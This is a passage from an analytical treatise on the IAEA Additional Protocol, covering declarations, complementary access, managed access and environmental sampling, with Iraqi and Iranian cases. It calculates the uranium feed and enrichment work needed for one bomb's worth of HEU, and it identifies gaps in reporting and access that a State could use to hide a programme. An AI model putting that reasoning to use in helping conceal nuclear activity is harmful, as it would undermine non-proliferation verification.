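| Impure uranium and thorium | Stocks above 10 and 20 tonnes | First declaration, then yearly |
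| Trade in impure material for non-nuclear use | Shipments above the same amounts | Yearly |
| Material exempt from safeguards | Quantities, uses and, for most of it, locations | First declaration, then yearly |
| Waste no longer under safeguards | Location and any further processing | Moves yearly, processing 180 days ahead |
| Exports of Annex II items | Item, quantity, place of use and date | Within 60 days of each quarter's end |
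| Fuel-cycle plans | The next ten years, once approved | First declaration, then yearly |

The yearly update is due by 15 May and covers the previous calendar year, so work that starts in early January can go unreported for more than 16 months. If nothing has changed, the State must say so. The Agency may ask the State to clarify anything in the declaration, and the two may agree on extra reports about operations at declared plants.

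### Research, buildings and factories

The duty to declare research covers work to develop a process or system for any main step of the fuel cycle, from uranium conversion to reprocessing. It leaves out basic science, medical and agricultural uses, and improved maintenance. A State must declare research it backs even if the laboratory is abroad, but private research only if it takes place in the country.

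The State's obligations also differ between the two kinds of research. It "shall provide" information about its own research, so an omission is a breach even if the responsible ministry never asked its laboratories. For private research it "shall make every reasonable effort" to provide the information, so the Agency would have to show that the State could have found out and did not try. The State must declare a university project to develop a laser for enriching uranium if a ministry pays for it, but must only make every reasonable effort to learn of the project and declare it if a company pays. Even the stricter rule depends on governments knowing what their own institutes do, and South Korea said it learned of laser enrichment experiments by its scientists while preparing its first declaration in 2004.

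For each nuclear site, the State provides a map and describes every building, including its contents if these are not apparent from its use. This would have forced Iraq either to account for Building 80 at Tuwaitha, where it ran its separators, or to lie about it. But the State draws the site boundary, and might leave out a building it does not want to declare. The definition of a site limits this by including nearby installations that provide essential services, such as waste stores and hot cells, and buildings used for Annex I manufacture. The Agency can also ask about a place outside the boundary that it thinks may be connected with the site, though here too the State only has to make every reasonable effort to provide the information.

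Annex I lists 15 activities. Seven concern equipment for enrichment by gas centrifuge, diffusion, laser, electromagnetic separation and three rarer methods. Four concern reactors: zirconium tubes, heavy water, control rods and very pure graphite. The other four concern irradiated fuel: transport flasks, machines that chop up fuel, tanks shaped to prevent a chain reaction, and hot cells. The entries are narrowly defined. For example, a hot cell counts only if it has a volume of at least 6 cubic metres and shielding equivalent to half a metre of dense concrete.

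For centrifuges, Annex I covers making rotor tubes, the thin-walled cylinders that spin, and assembling complete machines. It does not cover making bearings, motors, end caps or power supplies, although a State must report exports of all these under Annex II. A State's workshops could therefore make most of a centrifuge's parts without appearing in its declaration. The State also declares only a rough "scale of operations", so a factory could make a few hundred more rotor tubes than its customers need without the declaration showing it. *IAEA Safeguards Additional Protocol*, a 2009 paper by John Carlson on the website of Australia's Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade, raises this problem for States that already enrich uranium. It suggests that the Agency may need authority to track components in those States, but only where its assessment of the State calls for it.

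### Mines, yellowcake, exempt material and waste

Uranium ore is not legally nuclear material, so material accounting begins at a later stage of processing. Under the protocol, a State reports the location, operating status and estimated annual capacity of each uranium mine and each plant that concentrates uranium or thorium ore. It reports current output only as a national total, but must provide the figure for a single mine if the Agency asks.

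A State must also declare uranium and thorium that is not yet pure enough for fuel or enrichment, mainly yellowcake. It reports each location with more than 10 tonnes of uranium or 20 tonnes of thorium. It also adds up smaller stores of more than 1 tonne each and reports the total if that exceeds the same limits. INFCIRC/153 already required States to report imports of such material, and exports to non-nuclear-weapon States, unless the trade was for "specifically non-nuclear purposes". The protocol narrows this exception. States must now report exports for non-nuclear use that exceed 10 tonnes of uranium a year to any one country, and imports for non-nuclear use that exceed 10 tonnes a year in total. Iraq claimed that its yellowcake was for anti-tank warheads, but under the protocol that purpose would no longer exempt the stock from reporting. The duty to report ends only when the uranium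 is in its final non-nuclear form.

The protocol also covers nuclear material that is no longer under safeguards. States must report the quantities, uses and locations of small amounts that the Agency has exempted, such as the fuel elements from which Iraq secretly extracted about 3 g of plutonium. The Agency can also end safeguards on material in waste if recovering the material is impracticable. If the waste is intermediate- or high-level and contains plutonium, highly enriched uranium or uranium-233, the State must report its location. The State must also give 180 days' notice before processing the waste further, because a plant built to treat waste could recover the plutonium after all. Repackaging the waste does not count as processing.

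### How much uranium one bomb takes

The 10-tonne limit can be compared with the uranium needed for one significant quantity, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. At 90% enrichment this is 25 / 0.90 = 27.8 kg of uranium. An enrichment plant splits natural uranium, the feed, into this product and a depleted remainder, the tails. Suppose the tails still contain 0.3% uranium-235. Natural uranium contains 0.711%, and since the plant neither creates nor destroys uranium-235, the feed follows from the three percentages:

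feed = product × (0.90 − 0.003) / (0.00711 − 0.003) = 27.8 × 218 ≈ 6,060 kg

The tails are the rest, about 6,030 kg. Engineers measure the effort of separation in separative work units (SWU). They give each stream a value per kilogram that depends only on x, its fraction of uranium-235:

V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

The value is lowest for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as either becomes purer. It is 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the tails and 4.869 for natural uranium. The work is the total value of what comes out minus the value of what went in:

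work = product × V(0.90) + tails × V(0.003) − feed × V(0.00711) ≈ 5,400 SWU

Because V has no unit, the result is in kilograms, and one SWU is one kilogram of separative work. Iraq's planned plant of 1,000 centrifuges, designed to produce 10 kg of weapon-grade uranium a year, would have needed almost three years for this. A State short of uranium can use less feed by doing more separative work. If it reduces the uranium-235 in the tails to 0.2%, it needs only about 4.9 tonnes of uranium but 6,300 SWU. Both calculations ignore processing losses.

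So the feed for one bomb is well below the reporting limit. A State could hold 9 tonnes of yellowcake, enough for about one and a half significant quantities, without having to list it as a stock. It could hold more in stores of up to 1 tonne each, since these do not count toward the total.

The 10-tonne limit equals one "effective kilogram", the unit used in INFCIRC/153 to set inspection effort. In that unit, 10 tonnes of natural uranium counts the same as 1 kg of plutonium. But 1 kg of plutonium is an eighth of a significant quantity, while 10 tonnes of natural uranium can yield more than one and a half significant quantities. The unit makes sense for allocating inspectors, because natural uranium needs much more processing than plutonium before it can be used in a bomb, but it is a generous threshold for detecting a small enrichment programme. Iraq would still have had to declare its nearly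 400 tonnes of unreported uranium, which was about forty times the limit.

Other duties could still reveal a 6-tonne stock. If the uranium was mined domestically, the State must declare the mine and the concentration plant, however small. If it was imported for nuclear use, INFCIRC/153 requires a report with no minimum amount, though an importer who falsely claimed a non-nuclear purpose could avoid this by staying under 10 tonnes. Centrifuges need uranium hexafluoride, a gas made from purified uranium, and full accounting begins when the uranium is pure enough for enrichment. A State can ask for an exemption for up to 10 tonnes of natural uranium, but must then tell the Agency where the material is and how it is used. A State with a secret programme can therefore lawfully leave its yellowcake out of the declaration, but would break the safeguards agreement if it enriched the uranium.

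### Why a hidden plant takes several omissions

A secret programme needs uranium, equipment, people with the right skills, and buildings, and the items in Article 2 correspond to these needs. The U.S. State Department's *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2002), an analysis written for the Senate, argues that such broad information makes it substantially harder to conceal the early stages of a weapons programme. The Agency can also compare this information with what it learns elsewhere.

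To conceal its nuclear weapons programme under the protocol, Iraq would have had to omit its enrichment research and its manufacture of electromagnetic separators from its declaration, and misdescribe buildings at Tuwaitha. It would also have had to hide the uranium it extracted from phosphate ore and the yellowcake it had bought. Various outsiders could have exposed these lies. For instance, Brazil, Niger and Portugal had records of uranium sales, and foreign builders had seen the plant at Tarmiya.

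A government can still write a false but internally consistent declaration that looks like the honest declaration of a State with no programme. The extra items help only if the Agency has independent information to check them against, but they also make more kinds of information useful. Before the protocol, the Agency could learn little about compliance from a report that a factory was making rotor tubes, because no State had to declare such a factory. Now the Agency can check whether the State declared the factory, and has reason to ask questions if it didn't.

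Ten-year plans work in a similar way. A State declares them only once its authorities have approved them, and nobody expects it to list a secret plant. But if a State that has declared no plan to enrich uranium buys valves for an enrichment plant, the purchase needs an explanation.

### Checking an export against the importer's answer

Exports are the only part of the declaration that the protocol itself provides for a second State to confirm. Suppose a company in one country sells frequency changers, which power centrifuge motors, to a buyer in another. The exporting State reports what was sold, how many, when, and where in the receiving State the buyer intends to use them. The Agency can then ask the importing State to confirm the details, and that State has 60 days to reply. For a shipment on 1 January, the report is due by 30 May. Even if the Agency asks the next day, it may not have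 an answer until the end of July.

If the importing government says nothing arrived, either one of the two governments is wrong or somebody diverted the goods on the way. If it confirms the delivery, the Agency can compare the place of use with the importer's declaration. Frequency changers for centrifuges in a country that has declared no enrichment would raise a question even if the two governments agreed about the delivery.

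The check depends on the exporter's report. Pakistan and North Korea have not signed a protocol, so they do not have to report their exports under it. Other exporters do not have to report small lots of some materials. The limits for one recipient country over 12 months are 30 tonnes of reactor-grade graphite and, for heavy water, 200 kg of deuterium. A buyer could therefore order 25 tonnes of graphite from each of three countries without any of them having to report the sale. The exporting government also decides for itself whether the graphite is for a reactor. The check is therefore better at catching an importer who lies about a reported sale than at discovering a sale that the supplier wants to hide or does not understand.

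### Lists from 1997

The negotiators knew that lists of equipment would become outdated, so they made the annexes easier to change than the rest of the protocol. The Board can amend them on the advice of a group of experts open to all member States, and the change takes effect four months later. According to *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*, Egypt had wanted each State to approve changes for itself, and Spain had wanted the General Conference to approve them too. Either rule would have slowed updates, and Egypt's could have left different States with different lists.

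The Board appears never to have used this power. In 2005 it set up a committee on safeguards and verification (Committee 25), which DFAT counts as a step towards updating the annexes. The committee made little progress and lapsed in 2007. The IAEA's 2025 protocol with Saint Vincent and the Grenadines still contains the old lists.

Governments that supply nuclear equipment have kept revising the list from which Annex II came. They coordinate their export controls through the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose list was in its second revision in 1997 and its ninth by 2009. The group's *NSG Part 1 Guidelines* have since reached at least a thirteenth revision. Annex II does not fully reflect one of these changes. In a notice published by the IAEA (2000), supplier States extended their controls to plutonium conversion plants and their equipment, citing developments in nuclear technology. Annex II lists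 only complete systems for this work, as part of a reprocessing plant. An exporter may therefore need a licence for an item that its government has no duty to report to the Agency.

The age of the lists also shows in their definitions. A rotor tube counts only if it is between 75 and 400 mm in diameter and made of certain strong steels, aluminium alloys or fibre composites. A factory making 450 mm tubes falls outside the entry. Assembling those tubes into centrifuges may still count, because the annex describes only what a centrifuge "normally" looks like. The reprocessing entries mostly describe Purex, the standard method, which dissolves fuel in nitric acid. A plant that separated plutonium with an electric current in molten salt would not need the dissolvers or solvent extractors on the list, though it would still need hot cells.

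These gaps matter less because other parts of Article 2 do not depend on lists. The duty to declare research covers work on enrichment or reprocessing whatever equipment the laboratory uses, and the duty to describe buildings is just as general. The more serious weakness, present since 1997, is that Annex II is largely limited to equipment "especially designed or prepared" for nuclear use. It therefore leaves out most dual-use goods, which also have ordinary industrial uses. A programme that makes its own centrifuges mainly buys dual-use goods, such as machine tools and high-strength metals.

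DFAT recommends adding dual-use goods to Annex II and having States report the exports they refuse as well as those they approve. Reporting dual-use exports would leave the Agency with a great many innocent sales to sort through. Reporting refusals seems more worthwhile, because there would be fewer of them and in each case an exporting government has already found a reason to stop the sale.

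## Complementary access and its limits

A declaration is of limited use to the IAEA unless inspectors can visit some of the places it describes. The Additional Protocol calls these visits "complementary access" rather than "inspections", a term used in the older safeguards agreement, which has separate rules. Articles 4 to 8 and 10 of the IAEA's model text set out where inspectors may go, on what grounds, with how much notice, and what they may do there. Their rights are strongest on nuclear sites and weakest at places the State has never declared, such as those where Iraq built its main enrichment plants.

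### From a question to a visit

Under the compromise reached in Committee 24, the Agency needs no suspicion to visit nuclear sites and declared mines or material, but at most other places it needs a question or an inconsistency to resolve. According to *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*, the Agency can base a question on any information it has, and the Secretariat decides whether a question exists. The negotiators tried to define "question" and "inconsistency" but failed. They rejected Brazil's proposal to require a "significant" inconsistency because a State could then have resisted a visit by arguing that the discrepancy was too small.

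The Agency normally has to give the State a chance to explain a question before requesting access to resolve it. For example, a building missing from a site map may turn out to be a shed that the operator has since pulled down, in which case no visit is needed. The Agency can request access without waiting for an explanation if it considers that the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit, for example because the State might move equipment, but it may not draw a conclusion until the State has had a chance to answer. The protocol sets no deadline for the answer, so a State can get weeks of warning from an exchange of letters before it receives formal notice.

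The notice is in writing and gives the reasons for the visit and the activities the inspectors plan. It must normally arrive at least 24 hours ahead, or two hours ahead for another place on a site where inspectors are already carrying out an inspection or checking a plant's design. In "exceptional circumstances", it can be less than two hours. *Safeguards Implementation Practices Guide on Facilitating IAEA Verification Activities* (IAEA, 2014), written for governments and plant operators, gives the example of a shipment that might leave within the two hours.

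Most routine inspections under INFCIRC/153 require a week's notice, so the protocol's 24 hours is short by the Agency's standards. But for places outside a nuclear site, the protocol has no equivalent of INFCIRC/153's unannounced inspections.

In practice the notice can be longer. In one State, the Agency usually gives more than 24 hours' notice of visits to a uranium mine over 100 km from the nearest town, so that the authorities can charter a plane. The extra time does little to weaken verification, because a mine can't be hidden in two days. In another State, notice of a visit to a closed power plant arrived towards the end of the working day, when the staff had gone home. The authorities and the Agency then agreed that the Agency would send such notices early in the day.

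The visit takes place during regular working hours unless the State agrees otherwise. State officials may accompany the inspectors but may not delay them. To make short-notice visits workable, the State must issue multiple-entry visas, valid for at least a year, within a month of a request. It can still reject an inspector within three months of learning that the Board has approved that person.

After a visit, the Agency has 60 days to tell the State what it did. If the visit concerned a question or inconsistency, the Agency must also report the results as soon as possible, and within 30 days of establishing them. Because that period starts only once the results are established, slow laboratory work can delay the report without the Agency missing its deadline. The Agency reports its conclusions once a year.

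Under Article 8, a State may offer access to any other place or ask the Agency to carry out checks somewhere, and the Agency must make every reasonable effort to act on such a request without delay. A government facing a false accusation could clear itself quickly this way. However, a visit is weaker evidence when the State, rather than the Agency, chooses the time and place.

### What inspectors may do at each kind of place

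| Place | Grounds for a visit | Minimum notice | Permitted activities | If the State cannot give access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere on a nuclear site | To assure that nothing undeclared is there | 24 hours; 2 hours or less during another visit to the site | Looking, environmental samples, radiation detectors, seals | No alternative allowed |
| Declared mines, ore plants, impure or exempt material, and waste | To assure that nothing undeclared is there | 24 hours | Looking, counting items, measuring and sampling material, radiation detectors, records of the material, environmental samples | No alternative allowed |
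| Decommissioned plants | To confirm that they are decommissioned | 24 hours | Looking, environmental samples, radiation detectors, seals | No alternative allowed |
| Other declared places, such as laboratories without nuclear material and equipment factories | A question or inconsistency | 24 hours | Looking, environmental samples, radiation detectors, production and shipping records | Other means |
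| Any other place the Agency names | A question or inconsistency | 24 hours | Environmental samples; looking and radiation detectors only if the samples leave the question open | Nearby places or other means |

These rules make the location of an activity as important as its nature. Under the protocol, inspectors checking the reactors at Tuwaitha could have asked to see the Iraqi centrifuge group's building there at two hours' notice, even without grounds for suspicion. After the group moved to Rashdiya, an undeclared location, they would have needed a question to resolve and a day's notice, and at first could only have collected samples.

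At a place the Agency has named, inspectors may use "visual observation" only after sample results have failed to settle the matter. They can hardly avoid seeing a room while wiping its walls for traces of uranium, but the Secretariat explained during the negotiations that the term might include taking photographs, so they have no clear right to use a camera on a first visit. Because the samples have to go to a laboratory, a fuller examination will usually require a second trip.

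The State may also reply that it is unable to give access, but it must then offer "other means" without delay. For a declared factory or laboratory outside a nuclear site, these might be production records. For a place the Agency has named, the State may also offer adjacent locations, so inspectors might sample the soil outside a fence. A government can argue that it is unable to give access if its courts will not let it enter a private house, but not if it would simply prefer to keep a workshop closed.

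No independent body rules on this disagreement while the inspectors wait. If the State keeps refusing access, the Board has the same powers as when a State refuses a special inspection. Iran delayed visits to two undeclared locations for months in 2020, and the IAEA later reported finding man-made uranium particles at both.

#### New techniques and questions to staff

The negotiators also had to decide who could approve inspection techniques that did not yet exist. Algeria, Argentina, Belgium, Egypt, Slovakia and Spain wanted each State to agree to a new technique before inspectors used it there. Germany objected that inspectors would have different tools in different countries, and proposed approval by the Board instead. Under the final text, the Agency must show that a technique is technically feasible, obtain the Board's agreement and consult the State, but does not need the State's consent.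 The Board can agree by reviewing a proposal without objection. However, at places the Agency has named, the State can veto any technique other than sampling, visual observation and radiation detection.

The IAEA's guide lists more activities for inspectors than Article 6 of the Additional Protocol does. It lets them examine production and shipping records at a place the Agency has named, which Article 6 does not list for such places. It also lists interviews with operators, which Article 6 does not mention for any kind of place. Inspectors can ask questions, and most staff will probably answer. But the guide has no legal force, and a State that told its engineers to stay silent would not clearly break Article 6.

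### Selective checks

Article 4 forbids the Agency to "mechanistically or systematically" verify a State's declaration. The negotiators did not define these words, but their complaints about the older system suggest what they meant. Under INFCIRC/153, the Agency had to reach a technical conclusion for every material balance area, usually once a year, and some governments thought it did this without asking whether the effort was worthwhile. On this reading, the Agency may not visit every declared building in rotation, or visit enough of them to claim a statistically sound result for the whole declaration.

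The same article also guarantees access "on a selective basis" to nuclear sites and declared material, so a State cannot turn inspectors away on the grounds that nothing appears to be wrong. The Agency must still give a reason, but a general one is enough. In one case from the guide, inspectors were checking the design of a research reactor when they handed over a two-hour notice requesting access to the waste buildings on the site. The stated purpose was to assure the absence of undeclared nuclear material and activities.

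Germany had suggested random sampling as one way to choose places, but the United States objected and the final text does not include it. The Secretariat therefore selects places by judgement. Suppose a State has declared 200 buildings on its sites, undeclared work is going on in one of them, and inspectors enter 10 a year. If they chose at random each year, they would have a 5% chance of entering the right building in any one year, and over ten years:

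chance of at least one visit = 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

Judgement can do much better than random selection if the Agency has good information, and worse if the State knows what attracts the Agency's attention. But the Agency cannot calculate the chance of detection when it relies on judgement, the way it can when it measures a random sample of fuel elements.

Cost also influences where inspectors go. The Secretariat told the negotiators that it would normally request access on a site only when inspectors were already there for a routine inspection. This saves travel and allows two-hour notice, but most of the extra attention then goes to sites that inspectors already visit often. Many of these visits may settle only small points. At one nuclear research centre, inspectors walked round the site with the State's declaration and a satellite image, and found that two puzzling features on the image were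 a demolished shed and the shadow of a tree.

The IAEA reports carrying out more than 3,000 "in-field verification activities" in 2024, at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations. The term covers inspections, design checks and complementary access. The number of complementary accesses is probably far lower than the total, because most of the Agency's fieldwork is still checking declared material.

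### Managed access

Under Article 7, a State can ask for "managed access", which means special arrangements to protect commercial secrets or information that would help others build weapons, or to meet requirements for safety or the physical protection of nuclear material. Weapons-related information may need protection even when the inspectors are honest, because they come from many countries and a centrifuge design is dangerous in any of them.

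The Agency has to make arrangements if the State asks, but these must not prevent it from doing what it must to give credible assurance that no undeclared material or activities are there. Only Brazil tried to remove the reference to undeclared material and activities from this condition. Without that reference, a State could have shielded a room so thoroughly that the visit served no purpose.

A State may tell the Agency in its declaration where it expects to need managed access. The guide claims that States "are required" to give this advance notice, but the treaty text leaves the choice to the State. Early warning is useful because a surprise request at the factory gate causes delay.

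#### A visit to a factory with secrets

A hypothetical company makes carbon-fibre rotor tubes for a foreign enrichment plant. Its factory is outside any nuclear site, and the State has declared that the factory produces about 1,000 tubes a year. The Agency learns that the company has bought enough fibre for 2,000. The State says half the fibre became scrap. That is possible, but it is a lot of waste for an experienced manufacturer, so the Agency requests access. Based on the procedures in the IAEA's guide, the visit could run as follows.

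The State's nuclear authority receives the notice at nine on Monday morning. It names the factory, gives the fibre purchases as the reason, and lists visual observation, environmental sampling and a check of production and shipping records. The authority calls the company and asks what it needs to protect. The company wants to hide its winding machine settings and resin recipe.

On Tuesday officials arrive almost two hours before the inspectors and walk through the factory with the managers. They stop the winding machines, cover the control panels and switch off the computer screens. When the inspectors arrive, the officials check their credentials, and the company explains its safety rules and hands out numbered copies of the site map.

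The inspectors count the machines, look into the storerooms and examine the scrap. They also wipe surfaces in the test area, where traces of uranium would suggest that the site had been used for more than making tubes. In the office they compare the production and shipping records with the fibre purchases and the declaration. The company can cover the prices on its invoices, but not the quantities or destinations. Before the inspectors leave, security staff check their photographs for anything that reveals a secret.

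The arrangement works because the company wants to hide how it makes its tubes, while the inspectors want to know how many it made and where they went. Even if a storeroom held a secret new model, the inspectors could count the tubes under a cloth. But if the company claimed that the number of tubes was itself a secret, no covering or change of route could satisfy both sides. The protocol has no quick way to settle such a dispute. The Agency would have to treat its question as unresolved and, if it mattered enough, take it to the Board.

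#### The American exception

Article 7 does not mention military secrets as such. The United States, which as a nuclear-weapon State could choose its own terms, added protection for them to its protocol, in force since January 2009. Article 1 of that protocol excludes any case in which the Agency would gain access to "activities with direct national security significance", or to places and information associated with them. The United States decides for itself when the exclusion applies. It may instead let inspectors in and use managed access to protect the same secrets.

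For private property, the 2006 US law implementing the protocol also requires officials to seek the consent of whoever owns or runs the place. That person can refuse without giving a reason, and the government may then ask a judge for an administrative search warrant. A State with a comprehensive safeguards agreement cannot copy the US national security exclusion, because it has to accept every measure in the Model Additional Protocol. It can use warrants, but it must still give access to nuclear sites even if a judge refuses to issue one.

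### How far "anytime, anywhere" is true

Article 5 of the protocol lets the Agency name any location in the country, including military bases and private homes. This gives some basis for the "anywhere" in the common claim that inspectors have access "anytime, anywhere". *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* more carefully describes a right to "seek access anywhere in a State under certain circumstances". At an undeclared place, these circumstances include an open question about the State's declaration, and the State may still be able to offer an alternative to access.

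Complementary access requires advance notice and is restricted to working hours, so it is wrong to call it "anytime" access. Even in Iraq in 1991, where inspectors had much wider rights, guards delayed them long enough for equipment to disappear.

A day's notice hampers the search for small workshops and design offices more than the search for large plants. A government can remove documents, computers and a few centrifuge parts overnight, but removing an enrichment plant the size of Tarmiya, or cleaning the building well enough to defeat sampling, would take much longer.

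The grounds required for access leave a further gap for weapons design. The Agency can enter an undeclared place only if there is a question or inconsistency about the information that Article 2 requires, and Article 2 covers the fuel cycle, not bomb design. Iraq built Al Atheer partly to test explosives for an implosion device, and such tests need not involve any nuclear material. To enter a test site like this under the protocol, the Agency would first have to connect it with something the State should have declared, such as uranium used in the tests.

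## Environmental sampling and what traces reveal

Environmental sampling, the search for traces on surfaces or in soil, water and vegetation, works because every nuclear plant releases a little of the material it handles. In an enrichment plant, uranium hexafluoride that leaks from a pipe reacts with moisture in the air and forms tiny solid particles. They settle on ledges and stick to shoes, and they keep the enrichment the uranium had when it escaped. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Environmental Monitoring for Nuclear Safeguards* (1995), a study for the US Congress, concludes that filters can reduce such releases but not eliminate them.

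Particles like these may have given the United States its first hint of Iraq's electromagnetic programme. After invading Kuwait, Iraq held Westerners hostage, some at sites it expected the allies to bomb. It released them in December 1990, and laboratories then examined particles from their clothing. The claim that this was the first hint comes from a 1991 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which cites one official. That is thin evidence, but what inspectors found in Iraq a few months later makes the claim plausible.

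Inspectors brought back 464 samples of dust, soil, plants and other non-nuclear material from the first eight inspections of 1991. Some contained uranium with far less uranium-235 than the roughly 0.3% that commercial enrichment plants leave behind. Electromagnetic separators remove much more in one pass, and a sample from a collector that inspectors later recovered contained only 0.06%. Laser enrichment could also have explained the early samples, but nobody believed that Iraq was ahead of Western laboratories in it.

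By 1995 the IAEA's staff believed that routine sampling in the 1980s would easily have exposed Iraq's programme. They were probably right about Building 80 at Tuwaitha. But as the Office of Technology Assessment points out, Iraq might not have put its separators there if it had known that inspectors would take samples.

### The field trials

From September 1993 to March 1995, as part of Programme 93+2, the Agency ran 12 sampling trials in 11 countries that had agreed to host them. Inspectors mostly confirmed what their hosts had declared. This showed that the method worked, but the inspectors had known what to expect, so the unexpected findings are better evidence that sampling can uncover something unknown.

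In Australia, inspectors wiped surfaces in a building where a small centrifuge project had closed 14 years earlier. They still found enriched and depleted uranium, and some of it was more depleted than Australia had declared, because the scientists had fed their first centrifuge with uranium that was already depleted. At the Oak Ridge enrichment plant in Tennessee, the samples contained plutonium, which an enrichment plant does not produce. It had arrived years before as an impurity in uranium recovered from reactor fuel at Hanford, in Washington State. At another site, one particle of 30% enriched uranium matched no past activity there, and the best guess was that an earlier visitor had carried it in.

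The trials also gave some idea of how far from a site its traces can be detected. In Sweden, inspectors found cobalt-60 from reactors up to 20 km away. Plants growing 30 km from the Dounreay reprocessing site in Scotland contained clear traces of its operations, and a very sensitive instrument detected iodine from Dounreay and Sellafield in samples from Canada. But these were large sources that operated openly, and a small secret reprocessing plant would probably not be detectable from as far away. Off Japan, the sea had diluted the traces so much that sampling achieved little.

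Wiping surfaces inside buildings worked best. In enrichment plants, samples from common areas gave results comparable to those from the process rooms, since people and draughts carry particles around. An IAEA summary of the trials, *Environmental Monitoring Safeguards Applications* (1995), describes swipes combined with particle analysis as providing "unambiguous information about past and current nuclear activities". The Office of Technology Assessment was more cautious and expected that sampling would rarely produce conclusive evidence. The difference matters less than it seems, because a laboratory can establish beyond reasonable doubt what a particle is made of, but how it got there may remain in dispute, as the Agency discovered in Iran.

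In 1996 inspectors began taking baseline samples so that the Agency could compare later samples with them. *The IAEA Environmental Sampling Programme*, by Cooley, Kuhn and Donohue, reports that by June 1997 inspectors had taken baseline swipes at some 700 points in more than 45 plants and hot-cell complexes.

### From cotton cloth to conclusion

A swipe is a square of cotton cloth, 10 cm on each side. The Agency packs the cloths with gloves, bags and data sheets in a clean laboratory at Seibersdorf, near Vienna, where filters keep the air almost free of dust. It also tests the kits, because a single stray particle from another plant could lead to a false accusation. At the site, one inspector wipes the surface and a second holds the bag. They keep the same roles all day so that the person handling the clean bags never touches a dirty surface. They take several swipes at each point, double-bag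 them and send them to Seibersdorf under seal.

The Agency gives each sample a new number so that the laboratories do not know which country or plant it came from. Staff first measure its gamma rays through the unopened bag, then use X-rays to estimate how much uranium it holds. They use the results to decide how to handle the sample safely and which analysis to order. They archive some of the swipes in case somebody disputes the result or a better instrument becomes available.

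#### Bulk and particle analysis

In bulk analysis, chemists dissolve the whole cloth, separate the uranium and plutonium, and measure each with a thermal ionisation mass spectrometer, which heats the sample on a metal filament until its atoms evaporate and become electrically charged. A magnetic field then separates the isotopes, as it did in Iraq's separators, and the instrument counts them. According to the IAEA Bulletin's *Key Tools for Nuclear Inspections* (2002), the method works on less than a billionth of a gram of uranium or plutonium.

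Bulk analysis yields an average, and an average can hide the most important particle. Suppose a cloth holds 100,000 equal-sized particles of natural uranium, with 0.711% uranium-235, and one particle of 90% enriched uranium:

average = (100,000 × 0.711% + 1 × 90%) / 100,001 ≈ 0.712%

The average has risen by about an eighth of one per cent of its value. The Office of Technology Assessment gives the instrument's accuracy for this ratio as about half of one per cent, so the analyst would report natural uranium.

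Particle analysis avoids this problem by measuring particles one at a time. In secondary ion mass spectrometry, an ion beam knocks atoms off each particle's surface and into a mass spectrometer. An automated run can measure several thousand uranium particles and plot the enrichment of each. A particle enriched to 90% would stand out on the plot if it were measured, but a run that measures 5,000 of the 100,001 particles at random has only a 5% chance of including it.

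An older technique can improve the chance of finding particles rich in uranium-235. Analysts spread the particles on clear plastic and put them in a reactor, where neutrons split some of the uranium-235 atoms. The fragments leave tracks in the plastic, and particles rich in uranium-235 leave the most, so analysts know which to pick out. Bulk analysis remains useful because it tests the whole cloth and costs less.

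#### The laboratories

The Agency depends on its member States for most of this work. IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) lists 26 qualified laboratories, in 13 countries and at the European Commission, that analyse environmental or nuclear material samples. The countries include the United States, Russia and China. Britain has two of these laboratories, according to UKNNL (2026). UKNNL, the national nuclear laboratory, runs the one at Preston, and the other is at Aldermaston, where Britain designs its nuclear warheads.

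A State accused on the evidence of a few particles may well distrust a laboratory run by a rival's weapons establishment. The Agency addresses this concern partly by coding the samples. It can also send swipes from the same point to more than one laboratory, and it mixes in blank cloths and cloths with known contents to catch false alarms and misses. If a result does not fit the State's declaration, the Agency can order a new measurement, take more samples and question the plant's operator. It also discussed its findings from the baseline samples with the State before settling on them.

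A microscope search for plutonium particles takes four to six hours and gamma screening up to a day, but samples have to wait in a queue at the laboratories. *The IAEA Network of Analytical Laboratories (NWAL) and the Need to Expand* (Balsley, Humphrey and Baude, 2024) reports that the number of environmental samples rose from about 300 to 600 a year over a decade, while the network barely grew. The Agency's own laboratory can handle at most a fifth of them. The average sample now takes a month longer to process than in 2019. A new laboratory typically needs two to five years to qualify, so the Agency could not quickly add capacity if an urgent case produced a surge of samples.

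### Thirteen billion atoms

It may seem odd that anyone can measure the isotopes in an invisible speck of dust, but the speck contains a great many atoms. Take a round particle of uranium dioxide one micrometre, or a thousandth of a millimetre, across. The oxide weighs just under 11 grams per cubic centimetre, and 88% of that is uranium:

volume = π/6 × (10⁻⁴ cm)³ ≈ 5.2 × 10⁻¹³ cm³

uranium = 5.2 × 10⁻¹³ × 11 × 0.88 ≈ 5 × 10⁻¹² g, or 5 picograms

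atoms = (5 × 10⁻¹² / 238) × 6.02 × 10²³ ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁰

The particle therefore holds about 13 billion uranium atoms. In 1995, American laboratories needed about 5 million atoms to detect uranium and 5 billion for a full isotopic analysis, so they could have fully analysed this particle. A particle half as wide would hold an eighth as many atoms, about 1.6 billion, which was enough for detection but too few for a full analysis. The IAEA has put its own detection limit for uranium and plutonium particles at about a picogram.

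The rare isotopes limit precision, because an instrument that counts N atoms of an isotope has a relative error of about 1/√N from chance alone. The table assumes that the instrument registers 1% of the atoms, which is realistic for a good modern one. Natural uranium contains almost no uranium-236, so the last row assumes that the particle has picked up one part per million of it.

| Isotope | Share of atoms | Atoms in the particle | Atoms counted | Error from chance |
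|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium-235 | 0.72% | 92 million | 920,000 | 0.1% |
| Uranium-234 | 54 per million | 690,000 | 6,900 | 1.2% |
| Uranium-236 | 1 per million | 13,000 | 130 | 9% |

The enrichment is thus easy to measure, and the other two isotopes can be measured with more difficulty. Other atoms can interfere with the measurement. A lead-208 atom joined to an aluminium-27 atom has a combined mass of 235, and a small instrument can count the pair as uranium-235. Large-geometry instruments have a bigger magnet and a longer flight path, which let them separate such near-matches without losing most of the atoms. Even they cannot separate uranium-236 from uranium-235 with a hydrogen atom attached. Analysts estimate that contribution and subtract it, so measurements of small amounts of uranium-236 in highly enriched particles remain uncertain.

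### What the isotopes can and cannot establish

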